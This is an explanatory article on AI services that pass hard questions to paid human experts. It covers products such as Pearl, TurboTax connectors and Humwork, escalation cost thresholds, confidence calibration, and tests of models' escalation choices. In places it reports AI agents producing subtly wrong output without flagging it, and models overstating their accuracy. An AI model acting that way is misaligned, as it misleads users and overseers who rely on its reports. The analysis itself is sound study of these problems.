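# AI systems that pass hard questions to paid human experts: deciding when, checking the experts, and who is accountable

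## How a question travels from an AI system to a paid expert

Some question-answering services combine an AI system with paid experts who answer questions or check its answers. The AI system handles most questions. When a question is too hard or too risky for it, or when the customer asks for a person, the service passes the question to an expert such as a lawyer, tax preparer, vet or engineer. This is called *escalation*. The customer then receives either the expert's own answer or the AI system's answer with the expert's approval. Companies sell escalation to the public, to other businesses and, more recently, to people who run software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

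Suppose a tenant in California asks in a chat window whether her landlord may keep part of the deposit to repaint the flat. A language model drafts an answer. The *router*, the part of the system that decides whether to escalate a question and to whom, either sends her the draft or picks an *expert*, a person, licensed or not, who is paid to answer or check the question. If it escalates, it also assembles a *case file* containing the question, the facts so far, any AI draft and the reason for escalating. A lawyer works in *verification mode* when reading and correcting the draft, and in *answer mode* when writing an answer without seeing one. The answer then goes back to the tenant. The *platform* is the company that runs the router, recruits the lawyer and takes the payment. It charges the tenant, or the business whose website she was using, and pays the lawyer out of that.

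The standard signal for the router is *confidence*, the system's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right. The router escalates a question when confidence falls below a *threshold*. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If the system is well calibrated, about nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct.

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions, 800 with a confidence of 0.95 and 200 with a confidence of 0.60. If its calibration is perfect, 760 of the 800 answers are right, and so are 120 of the 200. With the threshold at 0.80, the router sends the 200 to experts and the 800 answers go to customers. Forty of those 800 are wrong, and each is a *missed escalation*, a question that the AI answered wrongly and should have passed on. Of the 200 questions sent to experts, 80 have wrong answers to correct, and the other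 120 are *needless escalations*, questions that the AI had already answered correctly. Moving the threshold above 0.95 eliminates missed escalations but raises the number of needless ones to 880. Perfect calibration lets the platform predict how many of each error to expect, but it doesn't eliminate either. If the system is overconfident and only 680 of the 800 answers are right, missed escalations triple to 120, and the confidence scores alone don't reveal the problem. The best threshold depends on how an expert's fee compares with the harm from a wrong answer.

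The commercial services below do not describe a number of this kind in their public documents. The decision to escalate falls to the customer, the business that builds the service into its own product, or an AI agent that follows written instructions.

### From paid question sites to a chatbot that sorts

People were paying strangers to answer questions online before there were chatbots. Google once ran such a service, Google Answers, and JustAnswer, which started in 2003, adopted the same model. By October 2017, according to Search Engine Land's *Answer engine JustAnswer now uses bots to route questions to human experts*, customers were paying about $30 on average to consult one of JustAnswer's 12,000 experts. Most of its competitors were gone by then. Google had closed Helpouts, its video-chat service with experts, in 2015, and had also closed Knol, another attempt at expert content. Greg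 Sterling, who wrote the report, thought almost nobody had combined quality, scale and a business model.

That month JustAnswer introduced Pearl, a chatbot it had tested for three years and trained on 16 million questions and answers from the company's records. Pearl could answer simple questions, but much of its work was sorting. If a customer wrote about a sick pet, it asked follow-up questions to narrow down the problem and sent the result to a vet before the consultation began. At some point it also asked whether the customer wanted to talk to an expert. The 2017 service therefore already had a router and a case file, and the customer decided whether to escalate. Andy Kurtzig, JustAnswer's founder and chief executive, said the chatbot saved experts the time they used to spend working out what the customer was asking. Sterling noted that a chatbot that has already asked sensible questions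 probably also persuades more people to pay.

The same path was still in use when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, sued JustAnswer in January 2026. Michigan Public (2026), a public broadcaster, reported the investigators' account. Someone clicks on an advertisement related to an online search and lands on one of hundreds of sites the company runs, such as AskALawyer.com. The Pearl chatbot asks further questions about the problem, and a form then offers to connect the visitor to an expert for $1 or $5. The pending lawsuit concerns the monthly subscription that came with that fee.

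### Pearl: an AI answer, a checked answer or a live expert

Other businesses can now also use Pearl to offer JustAnswer's experts through their own websites and apps. They can choose an answer from the AI system alone, an AI answer that an expert checks, or a checked answer followed by live chat with an expert. *Real-time Expert matching* (marcuspark, 2025), a post on the company's blog, lists a fourth option in which the question goes straight to a person.

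Every question that a client business sends to Pearl includes a field that sets the mode, so whoever writes the client's software decides in advance whether an expert will see the tenant's question about her deposit. The blog post matches modes to risk: AI alone for low-risk questions, an expert's check for medium risk, and a transfer to an expert for anything complex or high-risk. One of Pearl's models then classifies the customer's purpose, a second step picks out details such as statutes, vehicle numbers or diagnostic codes, and a third assigns the question to one of several hundred narrow categories, such as "California tenancy law". Pearl's software ranks the available experts in that category by score. An employee responsible for the category can overrule the label if the software has misfiled the question.

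If the client has chosen verification, the expert reads the exchange, then approves the AI draft or rewrites it. Pearl's documents differ on what the customer sees in the meantime. According to the developer documentation, *Conversation modes*, the expert reviews the answer before it goes back to the user. The enterprise page describes an AI answer that appears at once, followed by a check that Pearl says takes under three minutes on average. The blog post allows for either. Under the enterprise page's arrangement, the tenant could write to her landlord based on a draft that no lawyer had read. In both cases the client's program has to wait for the expert, so its developers must make it check for the result at intervals or give Pearl an address for delivering it.

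Software agents reach the same experts through Pearl's tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model find and use outside tools. Here the agent decides whether to escalate, guided only by a few lines of text attached to each tool. According to the text reproduced on Glama, a directory of such tools, the agent should use the AI-only tool for quick drafts and low-risk topics and avoid it for medical, legal, financial or safety-critical questions. It should use the expert tools when a problem is ambiguous, the stakes are high or the user asks for a person, and a separate tool, verifyAnswer, to have a professional check an AI's answer. Pearl's documentation also recommends the combined AI-and-expert tool for subjects on which the model "might have lower confidence". Neither text sets a numerical threshold. If an agent mistakes a high-stakes legal question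 for a simple one, it will pick the AI-only tool and no lawyer will see the question.

Pearl sells access by the mode, and its clients can resell it. The developer guide, Pearl's *Overview*, suggests offering experts as a free extra, a premium subscription or a source of revenue. Pearl also benefits from each checked answer, since the blog post describes feeding corrections back into training, and Pearl's website lists licensing expert data among its services.

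The company's figures need some care. The guide lists 12,000 experts, the same number reported in 2017, although the stock of recorded questions has since grown from 16 million to 30 million. Either the number of experts hasn't changed in nine years or nobody has updated the figure. In the blog post, the company claims a median matching time below 120 seconds and first answers that are right more than 95 percent of the time. It says it cross-checks accuracy with follow-up surveys and human feedback, but survey respondents can be satisfied with a legal answer that is wrong. The post was published with an unfilled placeholder where a link to the documentation should be, which suggests it is more marketing than engineering record. No independent test of the speed or accuracy appears to have been published.

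### Intuit: tax experts behind other companies' chatbots

Intuit makes TurboTax, the American tax-filing software, and sells help from tax experts with it. Customers can ask an expert questions on demand or hand over the whole return. In 2026 Intuit began letting people reach the same experts from inside other companies' AI systems, starting with an app in ChatGPT early in the year. In April TurboTax (2026) announced an add-on, called a connector, for Anthropic's assistant Claude.

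According to the TurboTax help page, a user who connects the app to ChatGPT supplies details such as age, wages, filing status, dependents and tax already withheld, and a tool estimates the refund or the tax owed. Another tool, "Expert connect", books an appointment with a TurboTax expert or puts the user through to one who is available. Intuit's suggested prompts include a request for help finding a tax expert. The user asks for the escalation, and the page does not describe the software flagging doubtful estimates and sending them to a person unasked.

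The question also passes between two companies. OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model that holds the conversation and calls the tools, and Intuit supplies the calculation and the expert. Anthropic takes no responsibility for Intuit's part. Its listing for the connector, *Intuit TurboTax*, names three tools (filing options, a tax estimate and an expert search) and says that Anthropic doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that they work as intended.

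In its announcement, Intuit promises "a real expert standing behind every calculation", but in the rest of the sentence it claims only that its network of 15,000 tax experts helped to build and train the system. Its help page describes the estimates in ChatGPT as "for reference only". So a user who receives an estimate can't assume that a person has looked at it, and has to ask for an expert if she wants that. The figure of 15,000 is Intuit's own, and there seems to be no outside count.

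### Humwork: an expert for a stuck agent

At Humwork, the customer takes no part in the conversation. The company's launch post appears on Y Combinator's *Humwork* page, a profile written by its investor. Analytics Drift's *An AI Agent Will Pay You* (2026) dates the post to 15 April 2026. At that time, the team consisted of the two founders, Yash Goenka and Rohan Datta.

The typical case Humwork's founders give is a coding agent that repeatedly fails to fix the same bug. The person who set the task may not know enough programming to see where it went wrong. With Humwork installed, the agent makes one call through MCP, and Humwork finds it an engineer. According to TestingCatalog's *Humwork A2P marketplace connects AI agents with experts*, the engineer receives the whole session, including code, error logs and documents, after software has removed personal details. The engineer replies in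 the agent's own thread, so the solution becomes part of the text the agent works from, and the agent carries on. The founders stress that the expert talks to the agent and not to the user, so the user may never communicate with the person whose judgement went into the product. They propose the same process for a legal agent that is unsure whether a clause will hold up.

Humwork's list of what goes wrong with agents begins with loops and repeated bad guesses, which an agent or a simple monitor could notice. It ends with the agent that "quietly produces something that looks right but is subtly wrong", which has no reason to call an expert. Humwork can help with the failures that an agent detects. The others are missed escalations, and the company's records don't show them because no call took place.

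This limits what Humwork's figures can show, even if they are accurate. The launch post promises a match with an expert in under 30 seconds, while TestingCatalog reports that the first reply takes under two minutes on average. TestingCatalog also reports more than 1,000 experts and an 87 percent resolution rate, with 2,858 questions resolved before the public launch. All of these figures come from the company, and the article carries a sponsored link to Humwork. The 87 percent covers only questions that agents chose to send, and the article doesn't say who decided that a question was resolved. As with Pearl, there is no known outside evaluation.

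The money to pay experts has to come from whoever runs the AI agent, although the founders often say that agents will pay humans to chat with them. The launch post gives no prices. Jatin Kundra, who works on the product, offered $30 in trial credits in a post on a software company's support forum. It remains unclear what an expert earns from a call.

### RentAHuman and the edge of the subject

RentAHuman is more famous and looks similar, but it invites customers to send someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. It opened in early February 2026 with the slogan that AI agents could hire people. The worker sends back proof, and once the customer approves it, the site releases the money it has been holding. An agent can act as the customer through the site's programming interface or through MCP.

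These are errands, such as collecting a package, which a language model cannot do at all, so there is no draft for an expert to check and no confidence score to compare with a threshold. An escalated question, by contrast, is one that the AI system could have answered itself, perhaps wrongly, and the problem is telling the good answers from the bad. The errand customer buys a person's presence at an address and proof of it, whereas Pearl, Intuit and Humwork sell judgement.

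RentAHuman is the one market of this kind for which outsiders have tried to measure how much demand comes from agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The site's account identifiers showed that 99 of them, or 32.7 percent, had arrived through the programming interface or MCP and the rest through the ordinary website. As a measure of AI demand, that share could be too high, because people can also post through the programming interface, or too low, because automated programs can use the website through a browser. After the launch week, the share dropped to 24.3 percent.

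*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) uses a larger snapshot, taken on 31 May, of 779 genuine task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 72 (about 9 percent) labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and they came from 20 displayed names. Nobody has verified the labels, and there is reason to think they undercount agents, because 300 of the 303 listings in the February data were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through the programming interface or MCP. Together the two studies give only a rough range for the share of listings that agents post, and neither establishes that any listing came from an agent acting on its own initiative.

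In the May snapshot, three quarters of the agent-labelled listings required action in the physical world, compared with 44.7 percent of the human-labelled ones. This supports the description of the site as a place for errands, at least for agents. YeckehZaare treats such differences as unconfirmed because a few requesters account for so many of the agent-labelled listings.

Few of the advertised places were filled. In February the 303 listings offered 12,049 places, and Mehta and Deshkumar's table puts the share filled at 0.8 percent, though other counts in their paper imply about 2.4 percent. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. According to Futurism, the task board filled up within a week with people advertising themselves for remote work. The site claims more than 787,000 profiles, a measure of the supply of workers that no study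 has checked. On rival markets in May, YeckehZaare found one listing at Human Pages and none at GoHireHumans.

AI agents also try to open accounts on Upwork, an established marketplace for freelancers, and post jobs they cannot do themselves, according to its chief executive, Hayden Brown, in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). She said the volume was small and the agents were "not very good at it" because they did not understand the work well enough to describe it.

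## Setting the rule for when to escalate

Whether the tenant's question about her deposit stays with the model or goes to a lawyer, the answer may be wrong, so the router has to compare the expected cost of each choice. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right, *q* the chance that the expert's answer is right, *C* the cost of a wrong answer and *E* the cost of calling the expert. Letting the model's answer stand costs (1 − p) × C on average. Escalating costs E every time, plus (1 − q) × C for the cases that the expert gets wrong. Escalation is cheaper when

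E + (1 − q) × C < (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p < q − E/C.

Escalating has the lower expected cost when p, the AI system's chance of being right, is below q − E/C, where q is the expert's chance of being right, E is the expert's fee and C is the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs $200 and a lawyer costs $15, the threshold is 0.875 for a lawyer who is right 95 percent of the time and 0.825 for one who is right 90 percent of the time. With the better lawyer and p at exactly 0.875, both choices cost an expected $25. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small language model that can call a larger one. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the version for an expert who is never wrong, 1 − E/C, which is 0.925 here.

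The same rule can be written as q − p > E/C, so the lawyer is worth the fee only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 7.5 percentage points. If the model has a 55 percent chance of being right on an obscure point and the lawyer has 60 percent, the gain is only 5 points and the question stays with the model, however unsure it is. The threshold for p never rises above q, however large the cost of an error, because passing a question to someone less likely to be right only adds mistakes. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) start from a similar idea in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They estimate the probability that help would materially improve an answer, and prove that the best policy is to ask for help when that probability passes a cut-off.

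The value of q should be the expert's accuracy on the questions that reach her, which are harder than average. In Shaikh's test on 257 programming tasks, the larger model solved 80.9 percent of all tasks but only 55.7 percent of those the smaller model had failed. If a lawyer is right on 95 percent of all tenancy questions but on only 80 percent of those that are hard for the model, the threshold for the hard ones is 0.725. Measuring q is part of vetting the experts.

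An error in p does more damage. Suppose the estimated p is 0.95 but the model is right only 80 percent of the time. The router calculates that the model's answer has an expected cost of 0.05 × $200 = $10, which is less than the $25 cost of escalation, so it sends the answer. The true expected cost is 0.20 × $200 = $40, so the platform loses $15 on every such question. Underconfidence also loses money. If the estimated p is 0.80 but the model is right 95 percent of the time, the router pays $25 to escalate questions when the model's answers have an expected cost of only $10. Shaikh proves that a router using this threshold loses, on average, at most C times the average gap between estimated and true p. Here the gap is 0.15, so the maximum average loss is $30 per question.

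### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model doesn't directly provide p, the probability that its finished answer is right. It produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with its own probability given the tokens before it. None of these probabilities is p, so the router has to estimate p some other way.

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88 percent, but only 79 percent of the answers were right. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one set, the model had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and state the chance that its guess was within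 a certain number of years. The true chance can be calculated from US life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models gave 34.2 percent and the true figure was 9.6 percent, while on easier versions they tended to be underconfident. This pattern makes hard questions look more like easy ones, so it is harder for a router to tell which to escalate. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this set, with average confidence within a point of their accuracy. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

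Training a model to state its confidence accurately helps less than one might hope. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their responses and gave high confidence to wrong answers too. They then trained one of the models with a reward for accurate confidence. Its success rate was 39.1 percent lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. They explain that this training can only reward or penalise numbers the model produces, so a model that almost never states 0.4 gets almost no feedback on it. Adding an earlier training stage, with examples spread evenly over the whole confidence range, improved results across 16 benchmarks.

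A router can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. If 12 of 15 answers state that the landlord must return the tenant's deposit and three state the opposite, the majority share is 0.8. A common refinement, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. It is calculated as −Σ s × ln(s), where s is each group's share. The 12–3 split gives 0.50, and fifteen identical answers give zero. Because semantic entropy is not a probability, the platform still has to convert it into p.

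Checking whether a model's answers agree won't catch a mistake it makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that recurred in all 15 samples from errors that varied. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where random guessing scores 0.5. For one Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly, so agreement checks can catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

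Reasoning seems to make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of hard four-option science questions, the smaller model's rate of matching wrong answers rose from 0.650 to 0.771. Reasoning also reduced the total number of errors, but unanimity among wrong answers became more common, which is bad for a router that treats unanimity as a sign of safety. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), one small Llama model was less accurate on the hard science questions where its answers agreed most than on those where they agreed least.

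Asking a different model works better than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model repeated the same error on a question, a larger Llama model also repeated it only 9.6 percent of the time.

Token probabilities require no extra computation when the model's supplier exposes them. The usual score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) obtained better calibration from the whole chain of reasoning than from the final answer alone. Once the reasoning has gone wrong, the wrong answer follows almost automatically, so its tokens have high probabilities.

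The last method is to train a separate predictor on past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, fitted a very simple one, with 2,305 parameters, to about 75,000 graded answers. It uses the language model's internal state at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They then asked what share of answers each kind of score would let through without human review if 95 percent of the answers let through had to be right.

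| Source of the score | Same kind of questions as in training | Six unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Second call asking the same model to judge the answer | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Predictor reading only the text | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Predictor reading the internal state | 62.1% | 20.7% |

The first row is worse than it would be for a leading model, because everything in the table comes from one small model with two billion parameters, and nearly all of the familiar questions ask for a fact contained in a given passage. The gap between the columns is more informative. The best predictor lost two thirds of its usefulness on unfamiliar questions, and it reaches even 20.7 percent only if someone resets the threshold using graded answers from the new sets. When left unchanged, a threshold that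 gave 95 percent accuracy on familiar questions gave 88 percent on unfamiliar ones. A platform that fits a predictor to tenancy questions and then opens an immigration service should expect a similar drop. Predictors are also worse at detecting repeated errors. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the best predictor for the same Llama model scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on repeated ones. Adding a second model's reading of the answer raised the score on repeated errors to 0.87.

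### Correcting the figure with past cases

A platform that knows how earlier answers turned out can correct p without changing the model. Suppose 320 of 400 past answers with a reported confidence of 0.95 were right. The router then treats 0.95 as 0.80, which is below 0.875, and escalates. Making this correction for every band of confidence is called *histogram binning*. *Isotonic regression* instead fits the records with a step function that never decreases, so a higher reported confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Both methods need enough cases per band or step. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten cases per band for histogram binning but sets no minimum for isotonic regression, which its tutorial describes as risky when records are few.

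*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two numbers, a and b. It converts the reported confidence r into log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), multiplies by a, adds b and converts the result back into a probability. With a = 0.6 and b = −0.38, a reported 0.95 becomes 0.80 and a reported 0.99 becomes 0.915. A corrected threshold of 0.875 corresponds to a reported confidence of about 0.98, so the router lets an answer stand only if its reported confidence is at least that high.

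The choice between isotonic regression and Platt scaling matters for routing even when their calibration scores are similar. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the two methods calibrated eleven small models about equally well. But isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases, which left a router few places to set a threshold. Platt scaling kept all the levels distinct. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 graded answers, but they tested it on school-style mathematics, and a correction fitted to one set of problems carried over unevenly to others.

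Recalibration cannot separate answers that the model scored alike. Suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.95 for each of 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Before correction, the router sends all of them to customers, at an expected cost of $40,000. After correction, it escalates all of them, at a cost of $25,000. With a score that picked out the 200 wrong answers, it would escalate only those, at a cost of $5,000. Alves and Vermeersch saw the same limit in their data. The model's stated confidence had one of the lowest calibration errors of the scores they tried, because it clustered near the model's average accuracy, but it was useless for deciding which answers to escalate. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of their own predictor from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its ranking of answers unchanged. A platform comparing scores should therefore look first at how well they rank answers,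 since it can correct the calibration afterwards.

A platform that escalates only its doubtful answers also has no expert marks on its confident ones, so it would be recalibrating on the doubtful cases alone. Kiyani and colleagues propose sending a small random share of the confident answers to an expert as well, and weighting the results to account for the sampling rate. If a platform escalates one in fifty of 10,000 confident answers and the expert finds six of the 200 wrong, it can estimate that about 300 of the 10,000 are wrong. At $15 each, the 200 reviews cost $3,000.

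### Before, during or after the model's attempt

A router that decides before the model starts can use only the question. It wastes no computing and can call the expert immediately. Pearl's clients do a version of this when they fix the mode for every question in advance. But some difficulties appear only once the model starts working on an answer, as when a tenancy question depends on whether a local ordinance overrides state law.

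If the router decides after the attempt, it has a finished draft to score. It can use all the estimates of p above, and the expert can check the draft in verification mode. But the platform pays for every draft, including those it discards, and the customer waits for the draft and then for the expert.

The third possibility is to stop partway. Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, a choice of when to stop collecting information and act. At each step the model updates its estimated chance of finishing with a right answer. If the only alternatives were to escalate now or carry on to the end, the threshold would be q − E/C plus the remaining computing cost divided by C. With a human expert the extra term is usually tiny. If finishing the draft costs 50 cents, the threshold rises from 0.875 to 0.8775, but if an agent still has $20 of computing ahead, it rises to 0.975.

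That formula leaves out the value of waiting, since a few more steps may show, with little computing, whether to escalate. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the larger one 90 percent. The formula's opening threshold was 0.828, so the small model escalated 62 percent of questions at the first token. A policy that allowed for later evidence escalated 40 percent of questions and got 96.0 percent right, while the formula got 93.4 percent right and used more computing.

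In the programming test, the small model escalated 37 percent of the tasks, on average 29 percent of the way through, and the pair solved about 75 percent. Stopping midway used 30.2 percent less computing than routing after a complete draft, with the same accuracy. The running estimate had an AUROC of 0.51 at the start, no better than chance, and 0.76 at the end, so an early decision rests on weak evidence. The test used one fixed threshold, one pair of models and a single run, and did not try the policy that allows for waiting.

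The helper in this work is a larger model, and stopping early saves computing. When the helper is a lawyer at $15 a question, stopping early mainly saves the platform time. The method better suits long-running agents like those Humwork serves, which can spend hours going wrong before they produce anything a router could score. Early stopping also doesn't help with errors that look like successes. When Shaikh disguised 30 percent of the failing questions in the simulation as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent and the escalation rate fell from 47 to 37 percent.

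### Triggers that ignore confidence

Some questions should go to a person whatever p is. The simplest case is when a customer asks for one. She may know something she hasn't typed, or have noticed that the draft answers a slightly different question from hers, and the model's confidence reflects neither. If she is paying the fee herself, she should also be the one to compare q, E and C. Intuit's connector and JustAnswer's chatbot already leave this choice to the user.

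The law can also determine when to escalate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to human intervention when a company lets software alone make certain decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them. Rules that reserve an act, such as writing a prescription, to a licensed professional also require a human, even when the model's p is 0.99. The router has to check a list of such cases for each place where the platform does business before it uses any confidence score.

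Danger signs are the third kind of trigger, and they can matter even when the model's answer is correct. If someone asks how many tablets are in a standard packet, the risk lies in why they are asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a working example. Adults can nominate someone they trust, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

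This is escalation only in a loose sense, because the reviewers do not answer the user's question and the contact is a friend or relative, not a paid expert. Automated detection followed by human review is still a good pattern for a danger trigger, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve a real emergency, and a detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 1,095 conversations, and only about one in twelve would be a real emergency. Messaging a friend or relative every time would itself do harm, while a reviewer can clear most false alarms in minutes. Review does add a delay. OpenAI's target is to review each case in under an hour, and in the meantime ChatGPT still points users to crisis lines and emergency services where appropriate. The announcement gives no figures for missed emergencies or false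 alarms.

### Putting a price on medical and legal harm

The $200 in the worked example is plausible for a deposit, where the tenant can lose only what she paid. For most medical and legal questions, nobody knows C precisely. The harm may appear months later, the customer may never connect it with the answer, and many customers will ignore the advice anyway. Customers also bear most of the harm, so the platform sees only part of it in complaints and refunds.

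Rare but very expensive errors can account for most of the average cost of an error. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong answers about tenancy cost $100 each and one causes a missed eviction deadline that costs the tenant $50,000. The average is $599, which puts the threshold at 0.925 for the better lawyer. A platform that had seen only the ordinary errors would use $100 and set the threshold at 0.80. The harm also depends on the direction of the error. Telling a patient with a heart attack to rest is far worse than sending a healthy person to an emergency room, but p does not distinguish between them. A router for medical questions should ideally estimate the chance of each kind of error and assign each its own cost.

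Once the stakes are clearly high, even a tenfold error in C barely changes the threshold, because the threshold can't rise above q. With E at $15 and q at 0.95, it is 0.65 if C is $50, 0.9425 if C is $2,000 and 0.949 if C is $20,000. The harder problem is then estimating p. To measure the model's accuracy near 95 percent to within about one percentage point either way, a platform needs roughly 1,900 graded answers that the model gave with that level of confidence, and few platforms will have that many for a narrow field of law.

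A platform can avoid pricing errors by setting a limit on them and deriving the escalation threshold from that limit. Alves and Vermeersch suggest a stricter accuracy target where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as an entry in a patient's record, and a looser one for a mislabelled support ticket. Kiyani and colleagues cap the share of cases in which the agent didn't ask for help that would have improved the answer. Both approaches are easier to explain to a regulator than a dollar value for a missed diagnosis. But someone still has to choose the limit, and that choice implies a value for C. Unless the platform sets separate limits for each kind of question, both approaches also count a missed deadline the same as a misspelt street name.

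### When the platform earns money from each escalation

So far E and C have been the combined costs to everyone involved, but a platform that maximises its own profit counts only its own costs and revenue. Suppose it charges the customer $25 for an expert's answer and pays the lawyer $15, earning $10 per escalation, and that a wrong answer costs it only $20 in refunds and lost business, while the customer bears the rest. For the platform, E is then −$10 and C is $20, so the threshold is 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the platform profits most by escalating every question. For the customer, who pays $25 and stands to lose $200, the right threshold is 0.825. On a question that the model gets right 98 percent of the time, escalating costs her an expected $35, compared with $4 for using the model's answer.

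A flat subscription reverses the incentive. If the platform collects nothing extra for escalating and still pays the lawyer $15, its threshold is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, and almost nobody reaches a lawyer. The customer can't easily detect too much or too little escalation, because she sees neither p nor the threshold.

Pearl has another reason to want escalations, because it trains on the experts' corrections, but its clients choose the mode and so partly decide when to escalate. Nobody appears to have published evidence that any platform inflates its escalations. The arithmetic shows only that some would profit from doing so.

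It would also be hard to prove that a platform had tampered with the threshold to earn more from escalations. With a threshold of 0.875, the rule sends the lawyer questions that the model would have answered correctly up to seven times out of eight, so even a router that nobody has tampered with produces a high share of needless escalations. Alves and Vermeersch found that even with the best predictor, 57 percent of the answers sent for review were already right. A platform could also earn more without changing the threshold, by leaving an underconfident score uncorrected. Alves and Vermeersch call underconfidence the safer error because borderline answers then go to a person, but it is also the more profitable error for a platform that charges for each escalation. An outsider could check for it by comparing the scores with how the answers turned out, but would need the platform's records.

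## Testing whether the right cases are escalated

A test of a router has to count both missed and needless escalations. This is easiest in a laboratory, where researchers know the right answers beforehand. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran such a test on eight language models. Each model had its own pattern of escalating, which neither its size nor its maker predicted.

### Eight models and the cost rule

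The test turns large records of human decisions into questions with two possible answers. The model has to predict whether a hotel guest will keep a booking, whether a lender will approve a loan, whether crowd workers will label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer will rate higher. The recorded decision counts as the right answer, so the person who receives an escalated case is always right in this test.

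In each case, the model first received the details, such as a loan applicant's credit score, along with a hint from a simple statistical model, for instance that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a score above 700. It made a prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The hint gives the model a rough estimate of how likely it is to be right. Without the hint, an observer couldn't tell whether a model that rarely escalates is overconfident or simply tolerates errors.

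The prompts gave costs only as a ratio. Some included the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating", which means it is best to escalate when the answer's chance of being correct is below 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent.

The baseline prompt gave no costs. For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju calculated the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases, which they call its implicit threshold. The threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 56 percent for the smaller Qwen model, so both acted on predictions barely more accurate than chance. It was 91 percent for GPT-5-nano and 92 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100 percent, which means that they would have escalated most cases even if the hint had stated 100 percent accuracy. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's,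 while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the prompt gave no costs to compare. But if a platform lets the model decide when to escalate, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano moves the threshold by 38 points without anyone deciding to change it.

The researchers then removed the hint, so a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate by finding the hinted accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80 percent against an actual accuracy of 78 percent. But its largest errors on individual types of case were an underestimate of 38 points for loans and an overestimate of 27 points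 for toxic comments. A platform that checks calibration only across all its cases could miss errors of that size in both directions.

Overconfidence and a low threshold are separate faults. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97 percent, but still escalated most cases. The two faults can also add up. A model that overstates its accuracy by 10 points and applies a 75 percent threshold is in effect using a threshold of 65 percent.

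Better prompts helped, mostly in combination. This table gives the share of decisions that agreed with the cost rule at a ratio of 4.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
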